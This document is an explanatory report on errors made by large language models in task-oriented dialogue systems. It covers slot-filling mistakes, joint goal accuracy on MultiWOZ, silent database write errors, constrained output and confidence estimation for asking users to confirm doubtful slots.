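# Large language models in task-oriented dialogue systems: errors in slot filling and database operations

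## How a conversation becomes a database record

A task-oriented dialogue system is a conversational program that completes a defined task for a user, such as booking a table, changing a flight or cancelling an order. Unlike a general chatbot, it has to turn the conversation into a database operation that looks up or changes a record. In *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trace the basic design to GUS, a travel-planning program from 1977, and note that this design dominated industrial practice for more than thirty years. Developers now give much of the work to large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. These models handle ordinary speech far better than the earlier systems did, but they can send a database a well-formed request that contains the wrong date.

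### One booking, step by step

A slot is a named piece of information that a task needs, and slot filling means extracting its value from what the user says. *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Wu et al., 2019) lists seven slots for restaurants: food, price, area, name, day, time and number of people. The list comes from MultiWOZ, a collection of more than 8,000 conversations between people that became a standard test for task-oriented dialogue systems.

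An exchange in Jurafsky and Martin shows the first half of a booking. A user wants a cheaper restaurant, and the system records price = cheap. It asks what kind and where. The user answers Thai food, somewhere downtown, and the system now holds price = cheap, food = Thai, area = centre. This set of slots and values is the dialogue state, which represents what the user wants at a given turn. The system has already translated the user's word "downtown" into the stored value "centre". It can now query its table of restaurants with these three values, and it offers one called The House.

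Suppose the user then books it (the rest of the example is invented). They ask for Friday at half past seven for four people, leave a phone number, and a moment later add that a cousin is coming, so five. The state now has eight slots, the seven above and the phone number. Before it can store anything, the system has to work out which date "Friday" means and whether half past seven is morning or evening. Then it sends the database something like this:

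```
INSERT INTO bookings (restaurant, date, time, people, phone)
VALUES ('The House', '2026-12-11', '19:30', 5, '07700 900123');
```

The database adds a row and returns a reference number, and the system writes the user a confirmation.

*DIALIGHT* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) formalizes how a dialogue system reads from a database. From everything said up to turn $t$, written $u_1, \dots, u_t$, a state tracker produces the dialogue state, $s_t = \mathrm{DST}(u_1, \dots, u_t)$. The database returns the matching entries, $E = \mathrm{DB}(s_t)$, and a response generator composes the next reply from the conversation and the entries, $u_{t+1} = \mathrm{RG}(u_1, \dots, u_t, E)$. The database receives only $s_t$, not the user's words, so a lookup in the wrong part of town still runs normally. In this toolkit, a slot with a closed list of values, such as price range, has to match exactly, while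 an open one, such as a name, may differ by a few letters. This allows for typos but could also match a different restaurant with a similar name.

### Three places for a language model

In its narrowest role, a language model only fills slots, and fixed code does everything else. In *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, Hudeček and Dušek (2023) prompted models to output only the values that had changed in the latest turn, in JSON, a text format for structured data. Ordinary code merged the changes into the running state and queried the database. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes a commercial version from Rasa, in which the model translates each message into short commands. For example, if a user sending John $55 writes that they meant $45 and also asks for their balance, the model outputs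 one command that sets the amount to 45 and another that starts the balance check. A developer's script sets the steps that follow and their order. The model cannot skip a step, but if it puts the wrong number in a slot, the script will transfer the wrong sum.

A model can also write the database query itself, usually in SQL, like the statement above. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 600 such tasks, including 190 in database management, which involve inserting, changing and deleting data. Most earlier conversational tests of this kind only allowed models to read data. Each task opens with an ambiguous request that the model has to clarify before it can write a correct query. GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in a scripted conversation and 17.00% when it could choose its own steps. These results are from 2025 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026,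 but the types of mistake are likely to stay relevant longer. A wrong query can still return an answer that looks normal to the user. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a query that runs without errors but groups by the wrong key, and of one that omits a filter the request required.

An agent has more freedom still, because the language model both holds the conversation and decides which tool calls to make. A tool call is a structured request to other software, with named arguments, such as `create_booking` with a date and a party size. *From Text to Voice* (2026) sorts tool-call errors into four groups. The model may misjudge whether to call a tool, pick the wrong tool, omit or invent an argument, or put the wrong value in the right argument. For Qwen3-Omni, a model that takes speech as input, wrong values were the largest group, at 39.5% of failures. Software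 can reject a call with a missing argument, but it accepts one with the wrong party size.

An agent can also work directly from the conversation so far, without a separate dialogue state, but then an outdated value can keep influencing the booking, such as "four people" well after the user has changed it to five. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) tested this in eight open-weight models by hiding the original mention of a value and measuring how much the model's support for that value dropped. The drop averaged 14.66 units of log-probability while the value was current and 6.31 after the user had replaced it. Four turns after a change, four of the eight models depended more on the old mention than on the new one. Larger models do better: on pairs of dialogues that differed only in a final cue, the share of pairs with both choices right ranged from 2.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters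 to 72.1% for one with 70 billion. The test did not include the strongest commercial models.

### Four operations and what a mistake costs

Databases offer four basic operations: create, read, update and delete. A read looks up a record without changing it. The other three are called writes.

Checking whether The House has a table is a database read, and an error here gives the user wrong information. If the system checks the wrong Friday, it may tell the user that the restaurant is full, and the user may eat somewhere else. The harm is usually small, and the user can ask again, but the next database write often uses values from the incorrect lookup.

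Storing the booking is a create operation. If the system writes 18 December in the date column instead of 11 December, five people arrive on the 11th to find they have no booking. The restaurant also holds a table for nobody on the 18th and loses a table's takings.

Changing the party from four to five after the booking exists is an update, and cancelling the booking is a delete. Both operations must first select an existing row, so an error can affect someone other than the user. If one digit of the reference number is wrong, the system may change a stranger's party size or delete their booking. The stranger is not in the conversation, gets no message and has no reason to check, while the user is told that the cancellation went through. A delete may also leave no row to compare later. Where a model writes its own SQL, an update with too loose a filter changes every matching row, which could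 affect hundreds of bookings.

### How slot errors compound

A booking is correct only if every value in it is correct. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in room Gates 104, for which a system records the time as 11:30. Two of the three slots are correct, but the appointment is useless because the time is wrong.

Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns at which every slot in the dialogue state is right. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a score of 1 for a turn whose predicted state equals the correct one and 0 for any other turn. Slot accuracy is more lenient. It is $(T - M - W)/T$, where $T$ is the number of possible slots, $M$ is the number the system missed, and $W$ is the number it filled that should have stayed empty.

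The accuracy for individual slots can be much higher than the share of bookings that are entirely right. If each slot is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, all $n$ slots are right with probability $p^n$. For the eight slots of the restaurant booking at 98% each, this probability is $0.98^8 \approx 0.85$, so about one booking in seven contains an error. To get 99% of bookings entirely right, each slot would have to be right about 99.87% of the time.

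Independence is only an approximation, and it underestimates joint goal accuracy in two published sets of results. Wu and colleagues' tracker got 96.92% of slots right over MultiWOZ's 30 slots. If errors were independent, its joint goal accuracy would be $0.9692^{30}$, or about 39%, but the measured figure was 48.62%. Kim and colleagues re-ran ten trackers, and all ten had higher joint goal accuracy than independence predicts. For instance, SOM-DST got 97.35% of slots right, which would give 45% under independence, but its joint goal accuracy was 52%.

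Slot-filling errors tend to occur together. Some slots are related, such as a hotel's price range and star rating, an example given in *Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019), and a system that misjudges one may well misjudge the other. Late turns are also harder than early ones, which have few slots to fill. Mistakes tend to stay in the dialogue state, too. *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) works through a dialogue in which an error at the second turn makes every later state wrong. With SOM-DST, 642 of 999 test conversations ended in a wrong state, and the first error mostly came near the beginning.

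Because errors bunch together, the 85% is somewhat pessimistic if real booking systems behave like these trackers. Bunching also means that a booking with one wrong value is more likely than usual to have a second. The count of 642 is arguably more relevant to a database, because a row stores the state at the time it is written, and bookings tend to come late in a conversation.

### What the older systems caught

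Before language models, most commercial systems had a separate component for each job. One assigned the user's message to an intent, which is a category such as "book a taxi" from a fixed list. Another, trained on annotated sentences, picked out the slot values. Hand-written rules chose the next step. In early commercial versions, according to Jurafsky and Martin, the system simply asked questions until all the slots were full, queried the database and reported the result.

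Rule-based dialogue platforms limited errors in simple ways. A slot with a closed list of values could not take any other value. The system could write to the database only where a programmer had scripted it. Speech systems could score their own confidence and ask the user to confirm a doubtful value. *Enhancing Pipeline-Based Conversational Agents with Large Language Models* (Foosherian, Purwins and colleagues, 2023) calls such platforms "more reliable but less human-like" and argues for adding language models to them while keeping the rules.

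Dialogue systems made errors without detecting them even before large language models, so how reliable they were depends on which errors one counts. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) separates two kinds. In a non-understanding, the system gets no interpretation of what the user said and detects the failure at once. In a misunderstanding, it gets a wrong interpretation and carries on. In the study, 46 people reserved conference rooms by telephone, over 8,278 user turns. The system could not interpret "erase reservation" because its grammar had "cancel" and "delete" but no "erase". This was irritating for the caller, but the reservation was unchanged and the system could ask again. Non-understandings made up 17.0% of turns. Misunderstandings made up another 13.5%, many of them caused by speech recognition errors, such as turning Thursday morning into Friday morning.

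The models made it possible to handle requests that no designer had listed. Bocklisch and colleagues note that a list of intents can run to several hundred entries and still fail a customer who says "I lost my wallet", which might mean blocking a card or replacing one. When their system asks a traveller about flying economy and gets the answer "sadly", it sets the slot to true. It needs only a description of the task, with no annotated sentences. It would also handle "Erase reservation". But a model that can interpret almost any input will also interpret input that the older system would have asked the user to clarify, and some of those interpretations will be wrong.

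### Errors that nothing signals

The first language models used for this task often broke the required format, an error that a program can detect immediately. Hu and colleagues found this error in 42.7% of the English dialogue states from GPT-3.5. Newer models now rarely break the format, but they still get many values wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models extract information into a prescribed structure. GPT-5.4's output passed the structural check 99.3% of the time, but 79.8% of its values were exactly right. The highest value accuracy of any model on text was 83.0%.

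Exact matching is harsh, since "United States" counts as wrong where the answer key has "American". The models also ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and the researchers' firm had its own model in the comparison. But even with partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.869. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) adds that forcing small models' output into a schema replaces formatting errors with wrong answers in a valid format. Retrying, the usual fix for formatting errors, doesn't correct these wrong answers.

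A silent error is a wrong outcome that no error message, failed check or statement by the system reveals when it happens. The table booked for the wrong Friday is an example. The booking passes the format check because it has a valid date and a whole number of people. It also satisfies the database's constraints, which are rules such as "the restaurant must exist" and "one party per table", because The House has a table free on the 18th. The user notices nothing wrong because the confirmation repeats the request, "Friday at 7:30 for five". An audit that compared bookings with conversations would find the mistake, but it would have to take place before the 11th to help the user.

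To analyze this or any similar error, we can ask what went wrong, which checks missed it, and who could have noticed it. Here, one value was wrong, both automatic checks missed it, and the user could have caught it if the confirmation had included the date.

The wrong value can come from outside the model. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tool results that were plausible and correctly formatted but false. Task success fell by roughly half across ten models, and the agents handled these results worse than open tool failures. A check against a specification does not always help. In one experiment in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents worked from documentation that gave the wrong date format for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings. With the check in place, 100.0% of their answers were wrong, compared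 with 97.1% without it.

Evidence on who finds such errors in practice is limited. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that had 4,286 automated tests. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, and the incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The study covers one system with one operator and counts only failures that had raised no alarm, which partly accounts for the tests' poor results.

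An illustrative calculation shows how the layers combine. Suppose that 10,000 conversations each produce one request to write a record, that 5% of the requests are wrong, that automatic checks stop 30% of these, and that users notice half of the rest. Of the 500 wrong requests, the checks stop 150 and users notice 175, which leaves 175 wrong records in the database, or 1.75% of the total ($0.05 \times 0.70 \times 0.50 = 0.0175$). None of these rates comes from a real system, and 5% may be too low. If each request had eight slots, each with an independent 98% chance of being correct, about 15% of requests would be wrong and about 520 wrong records would remain. Halving either the model's error rate or the share of errors that users miss would reduce the 175 wrong records to about 88. The calculation assumes that users are as good at noticing errors the checks missed as they are at noticing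 other errors. They are probably worse, because errors that pass the checks are plausible and therefore easy to overlook.

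## ChatGPT filling slots for hotel and restaurant bookings

In 2023 Hudeček and Dušek tested how well five language models, including the then months-old ChatGPT, could fill slots for hotels, restaurants, trains and other travel services without any training for the task. This was among the first tests of its kind, and the models scored poorly. Far stronger models have since replaced all five, but the experiment remains useful because it separates the effect of wrong slots from other causes of failed conversations.

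### From a message to a reply

The system calls the language model three times for every message. Dušek (2024), in *Looking for LLMs’ Limits in Dialogue & Data-to-Text*, gives the example of a user who wants a five-star hotel in the north:

1. The model names the domain of the message, which is hotels.
2. Code selects a prompt written for hotels, and the model returns the slots that the message changed: stars = 5 and area = north.
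3. Code merges these changes into the state it has kept since the start of the conversation.
4. Code queries the database with the whole state and gets four hotels back.
5. The model receives the conversation, the state and the database results, and writes a reply with placeholders, such as "We've got [count] hotels available".

The second step asks only for changes to the slots because, in early trials, the models could not reliably list every active slot at every turn. In one version of the test, the program searched a store of ten sample conversations per domain and put the two closest matches in the prompt. Beside each match, it placed a copy with some values corrupted, as an example of what to avoid.

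The method description specifies JSON output, but the hotel prompt in the appendix specifies pairs such as `pricerange:"cheap"`. The prompt lists six slots: price range, area, internet, parking, stars and type. It has no slots for the hotel's name, the day, or the number of nights or guests, so a model that followed this prompt exactly could search for a hotel but not record the details of a booking. The pipeline did not store bookings either. The reply prompt instructs the model to include a `[reference]` placeholder when it books, so a confirmation could appear even though no booking had been recorded.

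If the model had recorded area = south, the reply would still have been a count of hotels, and the user could not have noticed the mistake until they saw an address.

### MultiWOZ and Schema-Guided Dialogue

The test used two collections of recorded conversations. MultiWOZ 2.2 has over 10,000 conversations in seven domains, with 29 distinct slots. It comes with database files, so a program can run real lookups. Schema-Guided Dialogue is larger, with more than 22,000 conversations, 18 domains and 145 slots. It has no database, so Hudeček and Dušek pasted the recorded lookup results into the prompts.

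ChatGPT was run only on MultiWOZ, to save money. On Schema-Guided Dialogue, the other four models filled every slot correctly in 1% to 6% of turns, compared with 30% for a system trained on such data.

Recorded conversations have a drawback as a test. The user's next message is fixed, so it never reacts to a mistake by the model.

### What a correct state was worth

These are ChatGPT's scores on MultiWOZ, beside the best published results from trained systems at the time:

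| | ChatGPT, no examples | ChatGPT, with examples | Trained systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint goal accuracy | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Task success, using its own state | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Task success, using the correct state | 0.47 | 0.68 | – |

The scoring ignored capitalization and small typos. Even with examples, ChatGPT had at least one slot wrong at nearly three-quarters of turns.

For the last row, the researchers replaced the model's own state with the correct one from the dataset and kept the model, the conversations and the instructions for writing replies the same. The success rate rose from 0.44 to 0.68, so slot errors caused an estimated quarter of all conversations to fail. Another 32% failed for other reasons. One was that the models offered hotels or restaurants that were not in the database, which happened in 10% to 20% of the failed conversations that the researchers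 inspected.

The success score probably understates how much slot errors matter in a system that stores bookings. Dušek's slides describe the score as a check on the placeholders in the replies, and a reply can contain the right placeholders even if the dialogue state has the wrong day.

The low joint goal accuracy reflects the pipeline as well as the model. *An Improved, Strong Baseline for Pre-Trained Large Language Models* (Steindl, Kestler and colleagues, 2025) reports "programming oversights" in the code, including errors in the prompts and in the lists of permitted slots and values. When a model output a domain that did not exist, the program picked one at random, so the model could be prompted to fill the slots for a train journey from a message about a hotel.

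*ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking* (Heck, Lubis and colleagues, 2023) reports 31.5% for a January 2023 version of ChatGPT given no examples, more than twice the 0.13 above. The study used a different prompt and a slightly older version of MultiWOZ. Scoring the same outputs one domain at a time gives an average of 56.44%. Steindl and colleagues' table of earlier results lists that figure next to overall scores, which makes ChatGPT look much closer to the trained systems than it was.

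### With people at the keyboard

Six annotators with a background in linguistics or language processing then held 25 conversations with ChatGPT, covering 52 tasks. They judged 76% of the conversations and 81% of the tasks successful, and said the system captured their information correctly in 88% of cases. On average, a conversation needed 1.08 clarifications or corrections.

These figures are much better than the automatic ones, probably in part because a person who sees the wrong hotel can correct the system. But the sample was only 25 conversations, so the 95% interval around the 76% runs from about 57% to 89%. The annotators also had a written goal to compare the replies with and, unlike most customers, were looking for mistakes.

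User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the task succeeded. *Exploring ReAct Prompting for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Elizabeth, Veyret and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which 20 volunteers chatted with either an agent built on GPT-3.5 or an older system that chose its next step by handwritten rules. The older system reached the user's goals in 60.00% of conversations and the agent in 50.52%. Yet satisfaction was higher with the agent, at 65.47% against 54.10%. The researchers attribute this to the agent's fluent and confident replies.

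### Six kinds of slot error

Heck and colleagues found that ChatGPT omitted about 28% of the values that the system had proposed and the user had accepted. In one example, the system recommends a hotel called the Autumn House, and the user accepts and asks to book it for eight people for two nights from Tuesday. ChatGPT left the hotel's name empty.

A model can leave a value out of a database query even when it has picked up the information. Dokme and Heck examined 687 values that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model omitted from its queries. In 230 cases, the model's internal activity gave no clear sign that the slot was in use. In 197, the slot was clearly active and the model did not prefer a wrong value, but the query still omitted the correct one. In 38, the model preferred a competing value, and the rest were ambiguous.

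A model can also invent a value. When a user asked Heck and colleagues' system for a pickup from Pizza Hut city centre after 04:30, ChatGPT added that the user had no preference about hotel name or attraction type. Such "don't care" entries made up about 35% of the slots that ChatGPT filled when it should have left them empty. They do little harm in a search, where they only remove a filter, but an invented number of guests would become part of the booking.

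A value that is simply wrong is harder to spot. In an example from Singh and colleagues, whose extraction test covers many kinds of text, a meeting was about a new product for people aged 15 to 35, but a model recorded the target age as "25 to 35". A similar error in a booking would be recording 18 December instead of 11 December.

ChatGPT sometimes puts a correct value in the wrong slot. *Exploring Hallucinations in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Narrow Domains*, by Pan, Cadamuro and Groh, describes a user who was looking for a museum in the west and asked for details of one called Kettle's Yard. ChatGPT entered Kettle's Yard as the area, which left the name empty and lost the value "west". Human labelers found made-up or contradictory content in 85 (17.0%) of the 500 dialogue states that Pan and colleagues collected.

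A stale value is one that the user has replaced. Suppose a guest asks for a room from Tuesday and then says, "Actually, make it Wednesday." Hudeček and Dušek's pipeline keeps every value until the model outputs a change. If the model returns an empty output for the second message, that output is well formed, but Tuesday stays in the state.

Finally, the database may use a different word for a value. A user of Heck and colleagues' system wanted a "high-end Mexican restaurant", and ChatGPT recorded the price range as "high-end". The database uses "expensive", so an exact search for "high-end" finds nothing. ChatGPT ignored a list of permitted values in this way for only about 0.1% of the values it had to extract.

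### What constrained output can prevent

Constrained output forces a model to produce valid JSON, or JSON that fits a fixed schema. The schema lists the permitted fields, each field's type and, if a field accepts only certain values, those values.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability $p(t)$ to every possible token $t$. The constraining software works out the set $V$ of tokens that could still lead to a valid document, gives all others a probability of zero, and rescales the rest:

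$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{v \in V} p(v)} \quad \text{for } t \in V.$$

If the schema allows only north, south, east, west and centre for a hotel's area, the model cannot write anything else in that field. Requiring only valid JSON guarantees that brackets and quotation marks match, but does not restrict the field names or values.

A fixed schema prevents malformed output and nonexistent fields. It also rules out "high-end" as a price range and Kettle's Yard as an area, because both slots accept only listed values. It does not stop the model from swapping a taxi's departure and destination, because any place name is valid in either slot. The model can still omit an optional field, and it must fill a required one even when the user has not mentioned it, so the schema should allow an explicit "not given".

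A schema also doesn't prevent a booking for the wrong Friday, because 2026-12-11 and 2026-12-18 both fit the required date pattern. The software that applies the schema doesn't read the conversation, so it also accepts "Tuesday" after the user has changed the day.

A constraint can even hide an error. Suppose a user wants a hotel near the station, and the model gives "station" a probability of 0.90, "centre" 0.06 and "south" 0.04 (the numbers are invented). Without a constraint, the model writes "station", and the program rejects it and can ask the user. With the constraint, the model cannot write "station", so the probability of "centre" rises to 0.60 and "centre" goes into the query. Unless the system keeps the original probabilities as a measure of confidence, it cannot distinguish this "centre" from one the user asked for.

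Singh and colleagues measured the effect of enforcing a schema on 115 questions about meetings. People had transcribed the meetings, so there were no speech recognition errors. Enforcement raised the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's outputs that fit the schema from 86.0% to 95.6%, but raised the share of exactly correct values only from 23.7% to 27.0%. For GPT-5.4, both shares fell slightly. Extracting values from such long transcripts is much harder than filling slots for a hotel booking. On the test's shorter written passages, GPT-5.4 without enforcement got 82.5% of values right, but got the whole record right only 48.6% of the time.

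*Correct Choices, Failed Sequences* (2026) comes closer to the booking case because it tests dialogue states. In 96 conversations, two models, Jev and StartLux, always produced output in a valid format. When they worked out the state from scratch, the final state was entirely correct in 53.1% of conversations for Jev and 59.4% for StartLux. Jev reached 61.5% when it updated its own previous state, and 68.8% when it received the correct previous state at each turn. Inherited mistakes therefore lowered its accuracy by about seven points, but even without them it got the final state wrong in nearly a third of conversations.

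### Slot filling since 2023

Newer models do better in a pipeline like the original one. Steindl and colleagues repaired the code and ran nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on MultiWOZ 2.2, with two examples in the prompt. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had the best joint goal accuracy, 0.50, and Qwen 2.5 reached 0.47 with only 14 billion.

The Llama result depended on a second call after each answer, which asked the model to check its response and its format. Without that call, the model scored 0.03 because it mostly returned nothing. Its ability to understand a booking was the same in both runs, so a very low score in this kind of test may only mean that the prompt did not suit the model. The check slightly lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen's score, to 0.45.

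Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, did no better. Zhu, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, report that it scored 32.50% without examples and 38.43% with them. The same model scored 65.19% in their hybrid system, where small trained models select which slots to fill and the language model supplies only the values. Most of the deficit therefore seems to come from choosing the slots rather than reading the values.

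Dokme and Heck trained a small controller that uses a model's internal activity to detect which slots are in use, then adds or removes conditions in the model's query. Across five models, the share of exactly correct queries rose from 31.8% to 62.1%, but task success rose less, from 27.2% to 37.1%.

Training on examples of the task helps even more. In *STREAM* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B started at 54.49% joint goal accuracy on hotels and 56.18% on restaurants in RiSAWOZ, a collection of Chinese dialogues. After training on 2,000 public dialogues, it reached 97.67% and 90.44%. Some evidence also comes from real calls. In *Zero-shot Slot Filling in the Age of LLMs for Dialogue Systems*, Rana, Hacioglu and colleagues (2025) found that a small model trained on a larger one's output beat language models without this training by 26 F1 points on call-centre conversations. F1 combines the share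 of filled slots that are correct with the share of correct slots that the model found.

None of these studies measured the leading commercial models of late 2026 on dialogue state tracking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and Singh and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, the most recent OpenAI model in their study, on extracting facts from documents with its reasoning switched off. Current models probably do better than all of these figures, but by an unknown margin. A new run on MultiWOZ would not fully settle the question, because the conversations have been public for years, and both Dušek and Steindl and colleagues warn that models may have seen the test data during training.

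### Errors in the answer key

Some of the mistakes counted in these scores come from wrong labels in the dataset. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020), the version that Hudeček and Dušek used, corrected labels in 17.3% of utterances, but many errors remained. For *MultiWOZ 2.4*, Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) checked version 2.1's validation and test conversations twice by hand and changed the labels at more than 41% of turns.

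The most common faults were labels that omitted values the user had mentioned or included values nobody had mentioned. In one case, a user says only that they are planning a trip in Cambridge, but the label states that they do not care whether their hotel has internet. The test marks a model wrong for correctly leaving this slot empty. Heck and colleagues' list of ChatGPT's errors also contains a doubtful label. A user asks for a taxi to the restaurant, but the printed answer key gives the hotel as the destination.

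Ye and colleagues ran eight trained trackers on the old and new labels, and joint goal accuracy was 5 to 17 points higher on the new ones. The best tracker, STAR, rose from 56.36% to 73.62%. A later comparison in *Beyond More Context* (Lin, 2025) lists a trained 7-billion-parameter model at 60.65% on the original MultiWOZ and 79.94% on version 2.4.

Only a rough estimate of ChatGPT's score on MultiWOZ 2.4 is possible. Ye and colleagues report scores on both 2.2 and 2.4 for two trackers, which scored 8 and 12 points higher on 2.4. The same gain would raise ChatGPT's 0.27 to between 0.35 and 0.39. The true figure could be higher, because inconsistent labels also lower the score of a model that wasn't trained on them. Annotators disagreed about whether to record, for example, the area of a museum when only the system had mentioned it. A trained tracker learns the annotators' usual choices, including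 the poor ones, from thousands of conversations, while a prompted model has to guess. This may explain part of the large gains from training and from Zhu and colleagues' hybrid. Such a wrong guess lowers the benchmark score but would rarely spoil a booking, unlike a wrong day or a missing hotel name.

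## Asking the user about doubtful slots

A dialogue system can ask the user about a slot before acting on it. Asking about every slot would be tedious, so the system needs to estimate which ones are likely to be wrong. In *Know Your Mistakes*, Dey, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained language models to produce this estimate along with the dialogue state, a method they call accountability modelling. The system can then correct a doubtful slot itself or ask the user about it.

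### Accountability modelling

The model reads the conversation and writes out the dialogue state as usual. A small added classifier, the accountability head, also gives every possible slot a probability of belonging in the state:

$$p = \sigma(W\phi_t + b)$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the model's internal representation of the last token of its input, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ turns each result into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimizes $L_{\text{state}} + \lambda L_{\text{head}}$, where $L_{\text{state}}$ measures errors in the written state and $L_{\text{head}}$ measures the head's errors. On MultiWOZ, $\lambda = 0.25$ worked best.

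The system then compares the two outputs. If the state contains a slot with a probability below 0.1, the model has probably invented it, so the system removes it. If the state lacks a slot with a probability of at least 0.5, the model has probably missed it, so the system appends the slot's name to the state and has the model fill in the value.

In one conversation, a user wanted a moderately priced place to stay with zero stars. The model recorded this correctly but added an expensive restaurant. The head gave the restaurant's price range a probability of 0.02, so the system deleted it. In another conversation, the state recorded that the user wanted a park but not that it should be in the centre. The head gave the missing area slot a probability of 0.81, and the model filled in "centre". The system could instead have asked the user whether the park should be in the centre.

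Dey and colleagues tested three open-weight models on MultiWOZ 2.4, the version with the most thoroughly corrected labels. The table shows joint goal accuracy in percent:

| Model | Ordinary training | With the head | Self-corrected | Confirmed by a simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 64.34 | 67.13 | 70.51 | 70.78 |
| Mistral (7B) | 65.86 | 68.58 | 69.84 | 70.21 |
| Gemma (7B) | 62.12 | 65.05 | 66.27 | 66.32 |

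On Snips, a collection of single-sentence requests, Llama's score rose only from 92.43% to 93.71%, because there was less to correct. The head improved accuracy even before any correction, probably because learning which slots are relevant also helps the model write the state. Most of the gain came from missing fewer slots. With Llama, the share of turns with a missed slot fell from 23.72% to 14.44%, while the share with an invented slot barely changed.

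Self-correction can also introduce an error into a correct state. In one dialogue, a user turned down a 15:00 train from Cambridge because it left too early. The head gave the departure station a score of 0.75, so the system added Cambridge, which was not in the answer key. The user had not objected to Cambridge, so the answer key may be wrong here.

GPT-4o mini simulated the user. It read the conversation and a doubtful slot, then answered "Agree" or "Disagree". This setup mostly tests whether a second model reads the same text correctly. Dey and colleagues suggest that a real cooperative user would do even better, but they did not test this with people.

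The method also does not correct wrong values, which Dey and colleagues consider a minor concern. After self-correction, 29.49% of Llama's turns were still wrong. At most 27.27% of all turns had an invented or missed slot, so at least 2.2% were wrong only because of a value. If a booking is for 18 December instead of 11 December, for example, the date slot still belongs in the state, so a high probability from the head would be correct and the wrong date would stay.

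### Getting a confidence from a language model

To catch wrong values, a system needs a confidence for the value itself. The confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that of all the slots given 90%, nine in ten are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration sorts the slots into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

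Here $n_b$ is the number of slots in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of slots. A system can have zero calibration error and still be unable to tell which slots to ask about, for example when 90% of slots are right and every slot gets a confidence of 90%. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

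Besides training a separate head, there are three main ways to get a confidence:

- **Token probabilities.** The system multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. If a time consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, its confidence is about 0.94.
- **Agreement between samples.** The system generates the answer several times and measures how much the results differ. An older variant, in *Knowing What You Know* (2020), combines several trained trackers.
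- **Asking the model.** The prompt requests a number between 0 and 1, or asks whether a given answer is correct.

Asking the model how confident it was in its slot values worked badly. Sun, Dey and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Estimation for LLM-Based Dialogue State Tracking*, found that GPT-4's stated confidence had an AUC of about 0.53 on MultiWOZ 2.2, hardly better than guessing. Its calibration error was about 0.35, so confidence and accuracy differed by about 35 percentage points on average. Token probabilities from a Llama 3 model trained on the task reached an AUC of 0.722, while the same model's stated confidence reached 0.506. The training may have contributed to that low score, because the confidences it was trained to state came from ratings of how hard each turn was, and even turns rated hard got at least 0.7.

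Sun and colleagues then combined the scores by linear regression. This cut the Llama model's calibration error from 0.164 to 0.018 but raised its AUC only from 0.722 to 0.725. Correcting the scale of a confidence score is evidently much easier than making it better at detecting errors.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger et al., 2026) compared the methods on whole tool calls, using eight open-weight models with up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC was 0.76 for token probabilities, 0.72 for the best measure of agreement between samples, and 0.68 for asking the model. Agreement did poorly because ten samples of the same call often had the same meaning, including any mistake. The samples varied little because the models gave the tokens in a call an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to ordinary questions.

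An AUC near 0.76 is useful but leaves many errors undetected. On a set of harder requests, withholding the least certain 30% of calls raised accuracy from 79% to 86% among the remaining calls. Out of 100 such calls, 21 would be wrong. Withholding 30 would stop about 11 of the wrong calls, but it would also stop about 19 correct ones, and about 10 wrong calls would still go ahead.

Models make some of the remaining errors with very high confidence. *T-Lens* (2026) finds that uncertainty scores miss many calls to tools that do not fit the request. A model can likewise be almost certain, wrongly, that "Friday" means 18 December, in which case no confidence threshold will make it ask the user. None of these results covers the leading models of late 2026. Those models probably make fewer errors, but their confidence may not be better at identifying the errors they do make.

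### When a question is worth asking

A system should ask when the expected cost of a mistake is greater than the cost of the question:

$$p \times C > c$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the slot is wrong, $C$ is the loss from acting on the error, and $c$ is the burden of asking, mainly the user's time and patience. Suppose a wrong booking costs $60 and the burden of a question is valued at $1. With a 5% chance of error, the expected loss from acting is $3, so the system should ask. With a 1% chance, it is $0.60, so the system should go ahead without asking.

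The same 5% calls for different decisions depending on the operation (the costs are invented):

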